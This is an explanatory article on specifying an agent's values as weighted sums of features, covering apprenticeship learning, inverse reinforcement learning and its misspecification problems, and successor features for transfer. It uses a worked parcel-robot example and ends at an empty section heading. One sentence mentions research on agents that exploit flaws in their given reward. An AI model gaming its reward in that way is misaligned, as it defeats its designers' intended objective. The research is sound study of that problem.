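# Specifying values as weighted sums of learned features

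## What does it mean to specify values as weights on learned features?

To choose between actions, an artificial agent needs some measure of which outcomes are better. One way to provide this is to describe every situation by a list of numbers, called features, and give each feature a weight that sets how much it counts and whether it counts for or against. The agent then tries to make the weighted sum of the features large. Changing the weights changes what the agent pursues but not how it describes the world.

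The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by acting and receiving scores. Two bodies of work there make it precise, and both use the same short piece of algebra. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used weighted features to learn a task from an expert's demonstrations. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, used them to transfer behaviour learned for one goal to another.

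### States, actions, rewards and value

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard set-up, in which an agent interacts with an environment step by step. At each step, the environment is in some state s, the agent picks an action a, and the environment moves to a new state, often partly at random. A policy, written π, specifies the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. For simplicity, researchers usually assume that the agent sees the whole state and that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A problem of this kind is called a Markov decision process.

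Each step also brings a reward r, a single number for how good that step was. An agent that looked only at the next reward would often act badly, because a step with a low reward can lead to steps with high ones. The usual measure of a policy is therefore its value, the total reward expected from following it. Later rewards normally count for less, because each is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. Discounting also keeps the total finite when the agent never stops. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) points out that γ can be 1 if the task ends after a fixed number of steps, since the total is then finite anyway.

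The action value Q(s,a) is the expected discounted total when the agent starts in s, takes action a, and follows π from then on.

### Features and weights

Nothing so far determines where the reward comes from. Abbeel and Ng took highway driving as their example. A driver trades off a safe following distance against a reasonable speed, keeps away from the curb and from pedestrians, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Both of them could drive competently, Abbeel and Ng wrote, but they did not believe that they could confidently write down a reward function for driving well. What they could write down was a list of things that matter, such as whether the car has just hit another one or whether it is in the middle lane. Each item on such a list is a feature, a number computed from a state or from a transition between states. The vector of all of them is φ, and the reward is

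r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ,

where the vector w holds the weights.

The features describe a situation, and the weights set how much each feature matters. Barreto and colleagues compare the weight vector w to an animal's tastes, which change with thirst and hunger even when the available water and food stay the same. They also imagine a producer whose range of goods is stable while the prices change, so that each new price list is a new w. Only the proportions between the weights affect behaviour. Multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies every policy's value by ten and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

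### A robot in two rooms

Suppose a robot goes once through two rooms, moving parcels, and can work carefully or fast in each. Three features describe what happens in a room: parcels moved, damage done and energy used. Careful work gives (3, 0, 1.5) in either room. Fast work gives (5, 0, 2) in room 1, but (5, 2, 2) in room 2, where things break more easily. There is no discounting. The owner's weights are w = (1, −3, −0.2), so one unit of damage cancels three parcels and one unit of energy cancels a fifth of a parcel.

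| Room 1 | Room 2 | Parcels | Damage | Energy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 6 | 0 | 3 | 5.4 |
| fast | fast | 10 | 2 | 4 | 3.2 |
| fast | careful | 8 | 0 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| careful | fast | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.3 |

The best plan is to hurry through room 1 and slow down in room 2. An owner who cared less about breakages might set the damage weight at −0.5. Working fast in both rooms would then be the best plan, with a score of 8.2, because fast-careful would still score 7.3. The two plans score equally at a damage weight of −0.95. The robot's knowledge of the two rooms is the same in both cases.

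### Why a policy's value is a weighted sum too

Each score in the table is the weights applied to the totals for the whole trip. Scoring each room separately and adding the two scores gives the same answer. This holds in general, as Abbeel and Ng show in three lines. Write φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ for the features at successive steps and E for the expected value when the agent follows π:

value of π = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

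= E[w·φ₀ + γ w·φ₁ + γ² w·φ₂ + …]

= w·E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …] = w·μ(π)

The first line defines value, and the second substitutes r = w·φ. The third moves w outside the brackets, which is valid because the weights are the same at every step and the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations. The vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected totals of each feature from the start, with later steps discounted. For the fast-careful plan, μ(π) is (8, 0, 3.5).

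The environment and the policy determine the feature expectations μ(π), which don't depend on the weights w. The owner's preferences enter only when μ(π) is multiplied by w, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every choice of weights.

Suppose one way of working in room 2 always does 2 units of damage, and another does either 0 or 4 with equal probability, while parcels and energy are the same for both. Both have the same μ, so no weights on these three features can separate them. An owner who minds the gamble has to add a feature, such as one that is 1 when damage in a room exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise.

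### Totals from a given state and action

Feature expectations count from the start of the task. An agent in the middle of a task needs the same totals counted from where it is, for each thing it might do next. These are the successor features:

ψ(s,a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …], starting in s with action a and following π afterwards.

The same three lines as above give Q(s,a) = w·ψ(s,a). Averaging ψ over the starting states and the policy's first actions recovers μ(π).

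Successor features always belong to a particular policy π, because they depend on the actions π chooses after the first one. For example, if the robot works fast in room 1 and its policy is to be careful in room 2, ψ is (8, 0, 3.5), which gives a value of 7.3. With the same state and first action but a policy of working fast in room 2, ψ is (10, 2, 4), which gives a value of 3.2.

An agent could work out these totals with a world model, the part of it that represents its surroundings and predicts what follows from actions. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such a model with stored predictions. Given enough computing time, an agent can predict almost anything about the future by running its world model forward. A stored action value gives one prediction immediately, but it goes out of date as soon as the reward changes. Successor features fall between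 the two, because the agent can use them to calculate how good a policy is for any weights on the same features with one multiplication. They don't preserve the detail of individual steps, so the total (10, 2, 4) does not show in which room the damage happened. They also go out of date when the environment changes, for example when someone blocks a door.

The agent can learn ψ without a world model, because ψ(s,a) equals the expected features of the current step plus γ times ψ at the next state and action. Values obey the same equation with reward in place of features. Barreto and colleagues observe that any method for learning values can therefore, in principle, learn successor features.

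### When linearity says something

If we can choose any features, writing the reward as r = w·φ does not restrict which values we can specify. For an environment with n states and an arbitrary reward R(s), we can define one indicator feature per state, so that φᵢ is 1 in state i and 0 elsewhere, and set the weight wᵢ to the reward in state i. Exactly one feature is 1 in each state, so w·φ equals that state's reward. Every reward on a finite set of states is therefore linear in these features. If the reward also depends on the action, as the robot's does, the same construction works with one indicator for each state-action pair.

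With indicator features, ψ becomes a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each entry by the reward in that state and adding up the results gives the value. This table is the successor representation, which is the older idea. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that a learner should generalise between two states according to how similar their successors are. He used a navigation task to show how an agent can learn this representation by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction by comparing it with the prediction one step later. Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, illustrate the idea with a floor plan. Walls make straight-line distance a poor guide to which points are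 close, so the successor representation instead puts a point nearer to the places an agent can reach quickly from it.

An even simpler way to make a reward linear is to use the reward itself as the only feature, with a weight of 1. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues note in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that such a decomposition exists for any single reward function. But it is of little use. Brantley and colleagues point out that with one feature, all positive weights are equivalent to one another, and so are all negative ones. The owner can therefore only choose whether to maximize or minimize that reward.

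Saying that a reward is a weighted sum of features is a substantive claim when there are few features, or when someone fixes them before knowing the reward. For example, one of Abbeel and Ng's test worlds is a grid of 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 states. They divided it into 64 square blocks with one indicator feature per block. This reduces the number of weights from 16,384 to 64, but requires every cell in a block to have the same reward.

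The span of the features is the set of reward functions that some choice of weights can produce. The two-room example has four combinations of room and manner of working but only three features, and careful work has the same features in both rooms. The span therefore contains exactly those rewards that value careful work equally in the two rooms. Suppose someone is asleep in room 1, so the owner wants the robot to be careful there and fast in room 2. No weights can express that reason. Some weights produce the behaviour, but only by counting damage as good, because fast work in room 2 differs from fast work in room 1 only in the damage. When a reward lies outside the span, the usual fallback is the closest fit, which Di Ventura and colleagues describe as choosing the w that minimises the mean squared error.

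### Hand-written and learned features

Small sets of features also appear in early work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) represented the reward as a table when the number of states was finite, and as a weighted sum of features when the state space was too large for a table. For example, The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) suggests that one might record a car's average speed instead of its location at every moment. According to Skanda Vaidyanath's review, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell also showed that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the weights. Barreto and colleagues present successor features as a generalisation of Dayan's representation and acknowledge the resemblance to this work. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward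 Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which deals with agents that exploit flaws in the reward they are given, assumes linear rewards, uses discounted feature expectations and relates both to successor features.

Abbeel and Ng took the features as known, and people have mostly continued to write them by hand. Carvalho and colleagues report that this is true of most work on successor features, though they think features learned from experience could be better. A learned feature is a quantity that a neural network learns to compute in training, for example because it helps the network reconstruct what the agent observed. This training doesn't guarantee that the reward r is a weighted sum of the learned features, w·φ, so researchers commonly add a term to the training objective that penalises the squared difference between the two. Whoever sets the weights also needs to know what each learned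 feature measures, which somebody has to find out, whereas the author of a hand-written damage feature already knows what it is meant to measure.

### Reading out reward and reading out value

A linear readout is a score computed as a weighted sum of a system's internal features. It can represent the reward for a single step, as in r = w·φ, or long-run value. Machado and colleagues describe a method of the second kind, common before neural networks became dominant, that approximates this value directly as Q(s,a) ≈ θ·φ(s,a). The weights θ then have to combine the effects of the owner's preferences, how the environment works and the agent's own policy.

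Long-run value is linear in ψ, with the same w that gives the reward, but it is generally not linear in φ. For example, when the robot follows the policy of being careful everywhere, careful work has an action value of 5.4 in room 1, because a second room is still to come, and 2.7 in room 2. The step has the same features, (3, 0, 1.5), in both rooms, so no single θ can produce both values, although w gives the reward of each step exactly.

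Richer features can fix the poor fit. With one indicator for every pair of room and manner of working, θ can reproduce any table of action values. But if the robot's policy is to work fast in both rooms and the owner then changes the damage weight from −3 to −0.5, only one number in w changes, while three of the four entries in θ have to change, including both entries for room 1, where nothing ever breaks.

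## How can a machine match an expert's values from feature totals alone?

People who can't write down their weights can often still do the task, and Abbeel and Ng's method lets a machine learn by watching them. The learner gets the list of features, a world model, a planning routine that finds the best policy for any given weights, and some demonstrations by an expert. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is w\*·φ for some w\* that the learner is not given. The expert tries to earn that reward but need not do so perfectly.

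The learner computes the discounted total of every feature in each demonstration, then averages each feature's total across demonstrations. These averages estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E. The learner then searches for a policy π whose feature expectations μ(π) are close to μ_E. Retracing the expert's path would not work on a highway, because the traffic is different every time.

### Why close totals are enough

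Since a policy's value is w·μ(π), the expert and the learner differ in value by w\*·(μ_E − μ(π)). A product of this kind is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. So if w\* has length at most 1, and the two sets of totals are within a distance ε of each other,

|w\*·μ_E − w\*·μ(π)| ≤ ‖w\*‖ ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖ ≤ ε.

This holds for every weight vector of length at most 1, so the learner can do nearly as well as the expert without identifying the expert's weights. The limit on length only sets the scale. The robot owner's weights (1, −3, −0.2) have length 3.17, so a distance of ε in the totals lowers the value under those weights by at most 3.17ε.

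### Closing the gap

The simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms is the projection method. It keeps a running point μ̄, which starts at the totals of an arbitrary policy, and repeats these steps:

1. Set w = μ_E − μ̄. This rewards whatever the learner has too little of, compared with the expert, and penalises whatever it has too much of.
2. Find the best policy for these weights and compute its totals.
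3. Move μ̄ along the straight line towards the new totals, and stop at the point nearest to μ_E.
4. Finish if μ̄ is within ε of μ_E.

Suppose the owner of the parcel robot demonstrates the fast-careful plan, so μ_E = (8, 0, 3.5), and the robot starts with careful work in both rooms, (6, 0, 3). The difference, (2, 0, 0.5), gives the first weights. Under these weights, parcels and energy use raise a plan's score and damage has no effect, so the best plan is to work fast in both rooms, with totals (10, 2, 4). On the line between the robot's two sets of totals, the point nearest μ_E is about 40% of the way along, at (7.62, 0.81, 3.40). Subtracting this point from μ_E gives the next weights, (0.38, −0.81, 0.10). The best plan for them is fast-careful, so the robot matches its owner exactly after two rounds.

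But the final weights are in the proportions (1, −2.125, 0.25), while the owner's are (1, −3, −0.2). The robot behaves just as the owner wants in these two rooms, even though its weights reward energy use and the owner's penalize it.

No single plan has the intermediate totals (7.62, 0.81, 3.40). Abbeel and Ng mix policies to reach totals like these. The robot tosses a biased coin once before it sets out, then works fast throughout with probability 0.4 or carefully throughout with probability 0.6. Its expected totals are the weighted average of the two plans' totals. With k features, a mixture of at most k + 1 policies is always enough.

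In each round, their other algorithm, the max-margin method, finds the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin. It then adds the best policy for those weights to the collection, and stops when the margin falls to ε. For any weights the expert might have, at least one policy in the final collection is then within ε of the expert's value. The designer can try out the policies and pick one, or mix them to get as close as possible to μ_E.

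In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) identified the projection method as a case of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation technique from 1956. The totals that policies can achieve form a solid whose corners belong to policies without any randomness. The robot has only four such policies, but their number grows exponentially with the number of states, so a large problem has too many to list. Instead, each call to the planner finds one useful corner. Zahavy and colleagues added steps that take probability away from earlier policies that no longer help. With these steps, the number of rounds grows with log(1/ε), compared with roughly 1/ε² in the original analysis. They also cite a theorem that any mixture can be replaced with a single randomised policy that has the same totals.

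### How many rounds and demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng proved that both algorithms finish within a number of rounds of order

k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)),

and that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. For these bounds each feature lies between 0 and 1. The number of states appears in neither formula, because the learner only has to estimate k averages, however large the environment is.

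The bound on the number of demonstrations is very conservative. With 64 features, γ = 0.99, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total and 95% confidence, it is about 100,000. In the 128 by 128 grid with 64 region features, a few demonstrations were enough to approach the expert's performance. Moves in this grid failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction, and about one region in ten carried a reward. Abbeel and Ng compared their method with three kinds of direct imitation. The first repeated the expert's action in states where it had seen the expert and acted at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region, using either the expert's most frequent action there or the expert's mix of actions. The first needed far more demonstrations than Abbeel and Ng's method, and the other two never reached the expert's level because the best action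 varies within a region. Telling the learner which regions had rewards, but not how large they were, further reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

Their second experiment used a driving simulator. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than the rest of the traffic, and could change lanes or leave the road. Fifteen features described its lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The learner ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers then chose a policy by inspection. The table gives the share of time spent in collision.

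| Style | Demonstration | Learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Off-road, returning to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

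The learned policy reproduced every driving style, including the dangerous ones. The last two rows have the same demonstrated collision total, but the driver who aimed at cars got a collision weight more than ten times that of the driver who merely ignored them. So the weights can make sense, though the theory doesn't guarantee that they will. They could be checked only against the drivers' stated intentions, because there was no true reward to compare them with.

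### Doing better than the expert

A learner that matches a bad driver's feature totals drives badly too. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire pointed out that Abbeel and Ng's method guarantees only that the learner performs about as well as the expert, however good or bad the expert is. Syed and Schapire showed how the learner can do better than the expert when the designer knows the sign of each weight, for instance that damage is bad, though not how bad.

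They first flip the features where necessary, so that more of each is better and no weight is negative, and scale the weights to add up to 1. Then they set up a game. The learner picks a policy or mixture ψ, and an imaginary opponent picks the weights that make the learner look worst relative to the expert:

v\* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v\* is the same if the opponent moves first. The learner can then choose the best policy for whatever weights the opponent picks. That policy scores at least as well as the expert's, so v\* is never negative. When v\* is positive, the learner beats the expert by at least v\*, whatever the true weights are.

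To play the game, the algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert, and repeats. The final mixture gives every policy it found the same probability. The number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k for the projection method. Syed and Schapire's bound on the number of demonstrations also grows only with log k, and they believe this part of their analysis also applies to Abbeel and Ng's method.

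In their own driving simulator, an expert who drove fast and ignored collisions had 1.1 per second. The projection method copied both the speed and the collision rate, while the new algorithm kept the speed but had 0.5 collisions per second. A deliberately bad expert drove slowly, collided 2.23 times per second and left the road 8 times per second. The projection method reproduced all of this, whereas the new algorithm drove at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road, as it also did when it had no expert to learn from.

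The improvement comes entirely from knowing the signs of the weights. If the designer is unsure of them and includes both a feature and its negative, v\* is zero and the algorithm goes back to imitating the expert. Even with known signs, v\* is positive only if the learner can beat the expert on every feature at once. Suppose the parcel robot watches someone who is careful in room 1 and fast in room 2. Being fast in room 1 and careful in room 2 moves the same 8 parcels for the same energy and avoids 2 units of damage, so it is better for anyone who minds damage. But the opponent can put all the weight on parcels, where the plans tie, so the guaranteed gain is zero.

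### Choosing among the policies that match

Several mixtures of policies can have the same totals. If the robot's owner averages (8, 1, 3.5) over many trips, half of them may have been fast-careful and half careful-fast. They may equally have been half careful-careful and half fast-fast. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved this by choosing the most evenly spread distribution over paths that still matches the totals. Here it gives each of the four plans a probability of one quarter. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution always has the form

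P(path) = exp(w·f) / Z,

where f holds the path's feature totals and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal scores are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. To fit the weights, the learner raises those on features that the demonstrators have more of than its current model predicts, and lowers the others. It stops when the totals agree, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies.

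Ziebart and colleagues tried this on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, but 22 features described any route, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the best alternative method of learning weights gave 77.7%. The margin over that method is small, but they found it statistically significant.

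### What a demonstration leaves open

With the other two weights fixed at their true values, a fast-careful demonstration fits any damage weight below −0.95. Weights of −1 and −1000, for example, lead to the same plan in these two rooms. But if a new job allows, say, 20 extra parcels for one unit of damage, a robot with a weight of −1 accepts the trade, as would the owner, whose weight is −3, while a robot with a weight of −1000 refuses. The weights that the projection method found would cause a different problem, because they reward a robot for leaving its motor idling if it can.

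A demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about their values than one who never does. Under the maximum-entropy model with the owner's true weights, fast-careful scores 7.3 and fast-fast 3.2, so the owner chooses fast-careful about 60 times as often. With a damage weight of −1, the plans score 7.3 and 7.2, and the owner would choose them almost equally often. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows how strong the preference is, provided that people make worse mistakes less often, at the rate the formula assumes.

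Even exact knowledge of these frequencies would not determine the parcel and energy weights separately. In both rooms, fast work adds two parcels and half a unit of energy, so behaviour depends only on twice the parcel weight plus half the energy weight. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of ambiguity for linear rewards. Only some combinations of the weights can be learned from one environment, but the rest can be learned from others. For the robot, one such environment would be a room up a flight of stairs, where working fast uses much more energy.

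Their algorithm selects, for each demonstration, the environment expected to reveal the most about what is still uncertain. In a test with 100 mazes, one version was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes was after 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. An expert who wanders evenly around such a maze shows that no reachable place is better than another. If no available environment reveals some direction, more demonstrations don't help, and the learned reward can still be wrong in a new environment. The experts in these tests were simulated and behaved exactly as the learner assumed.

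### When people don't choose as the model assumes

Matching totals requires no theory of how the expert chooses. Inferring weights does, and people may not fit the theory. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined the three usual assumptions:

- The person always takes a best action.
- The person takes each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its action value, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality.
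- The person trades reward off against keeping their choices random, as in a generalisation of the maximum-entropy model to environments with chance.

They asked when a learner with unlimited data would still find a reward with the right best policies, even if it was wrong about how the person behaves. If the learner assumes perfect optimality, no departure from that assumption is safe. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, the person only has to take every action sometimes and the best ones most often. The maximum entropy assumption tolerates more error than perfect optimality but less than Boltzmann rationality.

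None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor. We can give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ without changing the best behaviour, because over a whole path the discounted additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state. The learner therefore can't tell whether the person's reward contains such additions. But they cancel only if γ is the discount factor the person actually uses. If γ is slightly off, a large enough Φ leaves a large remainder.

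In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured how far the inferred reward can be from the true one on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all policies alike. If the learner has the discount factor even slightly wrong, no method can guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the two rewards are almost unrelated. The same is true if the learner has a slightly wrong model of what actions do. These are worst cases over all possible rewards. A short list of fixed features leaves little room for arbitrary additions to the reward, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards may avoid some of the negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed.

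People may also not discount by a constant factor. Behavioural studies suggest that they weight a reward t steps away by something like 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant rather than the number of features. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of buying a gym membership, with a reward of −1, then exercising, with a reward of −16, and then getting a benefit of 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. A learner that assumes a constant discount factor, and values going home at zero, can explain this only if the person doesn't mind paying for memberships. Skalse and Abate proved that when people discount in this way, their behaviour alone is not in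 general enough to identify the right policy.

Simulations suggest that a wrong assumption about a person's irrationality does more harm than the irrationality. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a learner given the person's type of bias could sometimes infer the reward better than it could from a rational person. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality regardless did much worse. When a simulated person who could see only a few steps ahead walked to a nearby reward, this learner inferred that the distant one could not be much better.

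Records of an expert's behavior can be misleading in other ways too. A doctor's good decision may look bad if it relied on information that was never recorded. For such cases, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies demonstrators who are still learning the task, whereas earlier work had assumed that a person's policy stays fixed.

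Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct a tiny bias that ruins the inference, but it has to affect exactly the actions in the data, which they think is unlikely in practice. Under further assumptions, they prove that the expected squared error in the weights is at most a constant times the average error in the model of the person. In tests on grid worlds and a moon-landing game, some using data from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

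Much depends on those assumptions. One is that the data single out a unique set of weights, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. Another is that any change in the weights noticeably changes the probabilities of actions. The robot's two rooms violate both. Raising the parcel weight by 1 and lowering the energy weight by 4 changes no probability, so even a perfect model of the owner could not distinguish the old weights from the new ones, though a demonstration on the stairs could.

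## How do successor features carry behaviour over to new weights?

An agent that has learned to act well under one set of weights would normally have to learn again when the weights change. Barreto and colleagues designed successor features to avoid most of this relearning. The agent keeps the policies it has learned, along with predictions of the feature totals each one leads to. When new weights arrive, it scores those predictions with the new weights and combines the stored policies into a new one before practising the new task.

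### Learning the totals

Successor features obey the same step-by-step equation as values, with features in place of rewards. In symbols, this Bellman equation is

ψ(s,a) = E[φ(s,a,s′) + γψ(s′,π(s′))],

where s′ is the state that follows. To learn ψ from experience, the agent moves its estimate after each step part of the way towards the right-hand side:

ψ(s,a) ← ψ(s,a) + α[φ + γψ(s′,π(s′)) − ψ(s,a)],

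where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The update contains no reward. It uses the action that π would take next, whatever the agent actually does next, so the agent can go on improving ψ for an old policy while it follows a new one.

The agent also needs the new weight vector. Someone may supply it, or the agent can estimate it by linear regression, fitting w·φ to the rewards it receives. Three observations are enough for the parcel robot. If careful work earns 2.7, fast work in room 1 earns 4.6 and fast work in room 2 earns −1.4, the only weights that fit are (1, −3, −0.2). These rewards separate the parcel weight from the energy weight, which no number of demonstrations in these two rooms could have done.

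### Combining stored policies

Suppose that the robot has stored only two policies, careful everywhere and fast everywhere, and then receives the weights (1, −3, −0.2). It computes w·ψ for each action under each stored policy. In room 1 the results are:

| Action in room 1 | Then follow the careful policy | Then follow the fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| careful | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| fast | 7.3 | 3.2 |

The highest entry is 7.3, so the robot works fast in room 1. Room 2 is the last room, and careful work there scores 2.7 against −1.4 for fast work, so the robot works carefully. This fast-careful plan scores 7.3, while the stored policies score only 5.4 and 3.2. If the owner changes the damage weight to −0.5, the same stored totals lead the robot to work fast in both rooms, for a score of 8.2.

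This rule is generalised policy improvement. In each state, the agent picks the action with the highest value under any of the stored policies:

π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ w·ψᵢ(s,a).

In the two rooms, one stored policy would have been enough. Choosing the best action under the careful policy alone gives fast-careful, because nothing the robot does in room 1 affects room 2. A longer task shows why it helps to store several. Suppose the robot stands at a junction, with a parcel three steps to the right and a charger three steps to the left, and that later rewards count slightly less. One stored policy always heads for the parcel and the other always heads for the charger. If the parcel is worth more, the parcel policy gives the highest value at the junction, so the robot goes right. Once it has the parcel, that policy earns no further reward, so the charger policy gives the highest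 value and the robot turns round. It collects both, which neither stored policy does. With the charger policy alone, the robot would not have gone right, because stepping right and then turning back only delays the charge.

### Why the combination is never worse

Barreto and colleagues proved that the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy, from every state. Write Qmax(s,a) for the highest value that any stored policy gives to action a in state s, and assume for now that these values are exact. For every stored policy πᵢ,

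E[r + γ max_b Qmax(s′,b)] ≥ E[r + γQᵢ(s′,πᵢ(s′))] = Qᵢ(s,a),

because the best entry at s′ is at least as high as the entry for the action that πᵢ would choose there. This holds for all of the stored policies, so the left-hand side is at least Qmax(s,a).

The left-hand side is the value of taking a, choosing the next action by the combined rule, and then committing to one stored policy. So delaying that commitment by one step never lowers the value. The same argument applies to each further delay, and an agent that delays forever is following the combined policy.

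Learned values have errors. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the guarantee becomes

Q(s,a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s,a) − 2ε/(1−γ).

At γ = 0.95, the combined policy's value can therefore be up to 40ε below that of the best stored policy. Taking a maximum also makes the agent prone to picking actions whose value it has overestimated, so in their experiments Barreto and colleagues kept updating whichever stored ψ determined the current action.

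### How much a change of weights can cost

Doing at least as well as the stored policies is worth little if they are all bad at the new task. A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible one. Suppose that each stored policy πⱼ is optimal for some weights wⱼ, and let φmax be the greatest length of the feature vector in any single step. Then for new weights w,

loss ≤ 2/(1−γ) · (φmax · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε).

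Leaving ε aside, the loss is at most proportional to the distance from the new weights w to the nearest weights wⱼ for which the agent has a policy πⱼ. Moving from w to wⱼ changes the reward of any single step by at most φmax‖w − wⱼ‖, so it changes the value of any policy by at most that amount divided by 1 − γ. The value of the best policy for w therefore drops by at most this much when it is scored under wⱼ, and πⱼ does at least as well under wⱼ. Scoring πⱼ under w instead lowers its value by at most the same amount again, which accounts for the factor of 2. The combined policy is at least as good as πⱼ, so the limit applies to it too.

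Barreto and colleagues suggest two uses for this result. A designer could spread the trained weight vectors so that every task of interest lies near one of them. An agent with limited memory could store a new ψ only when the new weights are far from all the old ones.

The bound can be much larger than the actual loss. Suppose the robot has stored only the fast-careful policy, which is optimal at a damage weight of −3, and the owner changes that weight to −0.5. The distance is 2.5 and φmax is about 5.7, so for a two-step task without discounting the bound allows a loss of about 57 points. The actual loss is zero, because the improvement step finds the fast-fast plan. The distance between weight vectors also depends on their overall scale, which doesn't affect behaviour, so comparing distances makes more sense after scaling the vectors to a common length.

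### Navigation and robot-arm experiments

In the first experiment, an agent moved through four connected rooms containing 12 objects of three kinds. It picked up objects by passing over them, and each trip ended when it reached a goal in the farthest room. The goal was always worth 1, while the value of each kind of object changed every 20,000 steps to a random number between −1 and 1. Each set of values defined a new task, and the agent faced 250 tasks in sequence. A weighted sum of four features, one for each kind of object and one for the goal, gives the exact reward in every task.

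Barreto and colleagues compared their successor-feature agent with Q-learning, a standard method that started afresh on each task, and with probabilistic policy reuse, which sometimes follows an old policy while it learns a new one. Policy reuse achieved about twice the average return of Q-learning, and successor features achieved more than twice the return of policy reuse. The researchers tried 27 settings for policy reuse and nine for successor features and reported the best of each, so the tuning did not favour successor features. Agents that learned their features from the first 20 tasks did about as well as the one that received the exact features.

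In a further test, the agent kept learning successor features but stopped combining policies. It started ahead of policy reuse but later settled at the same level, so the lasting advantage came from generalised policy improvement. In another test, adding six useless features, or random noise on all the features, lowered performance gradually. The agent was helped by a signal whenever the task changed and by being able to store a ψ for every task it had met.

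The second experiment used a simulated arm with two joints that had to reach one of 12 targets. Barreto and colleagues trained the agent on four of them, for 200,000 steps each, and also tested it on the other eight. They compared it with deep Q-learning, which estimates action values with a neural network. A score of 1 meant doing as well as a network trained on that target alone, and 0 meant doing no better than an untrained one. The successor-feature agent quickly came close to optimal on each target it practised, and practice on one target also improved its results on all the others, including the eight test targets. But its 12 features were the distances to all 12 targets, so while it practised reaching one, it also learned to predict how far the arm would be from the other eleven, including those it never trained to reach.

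### One network for many policies

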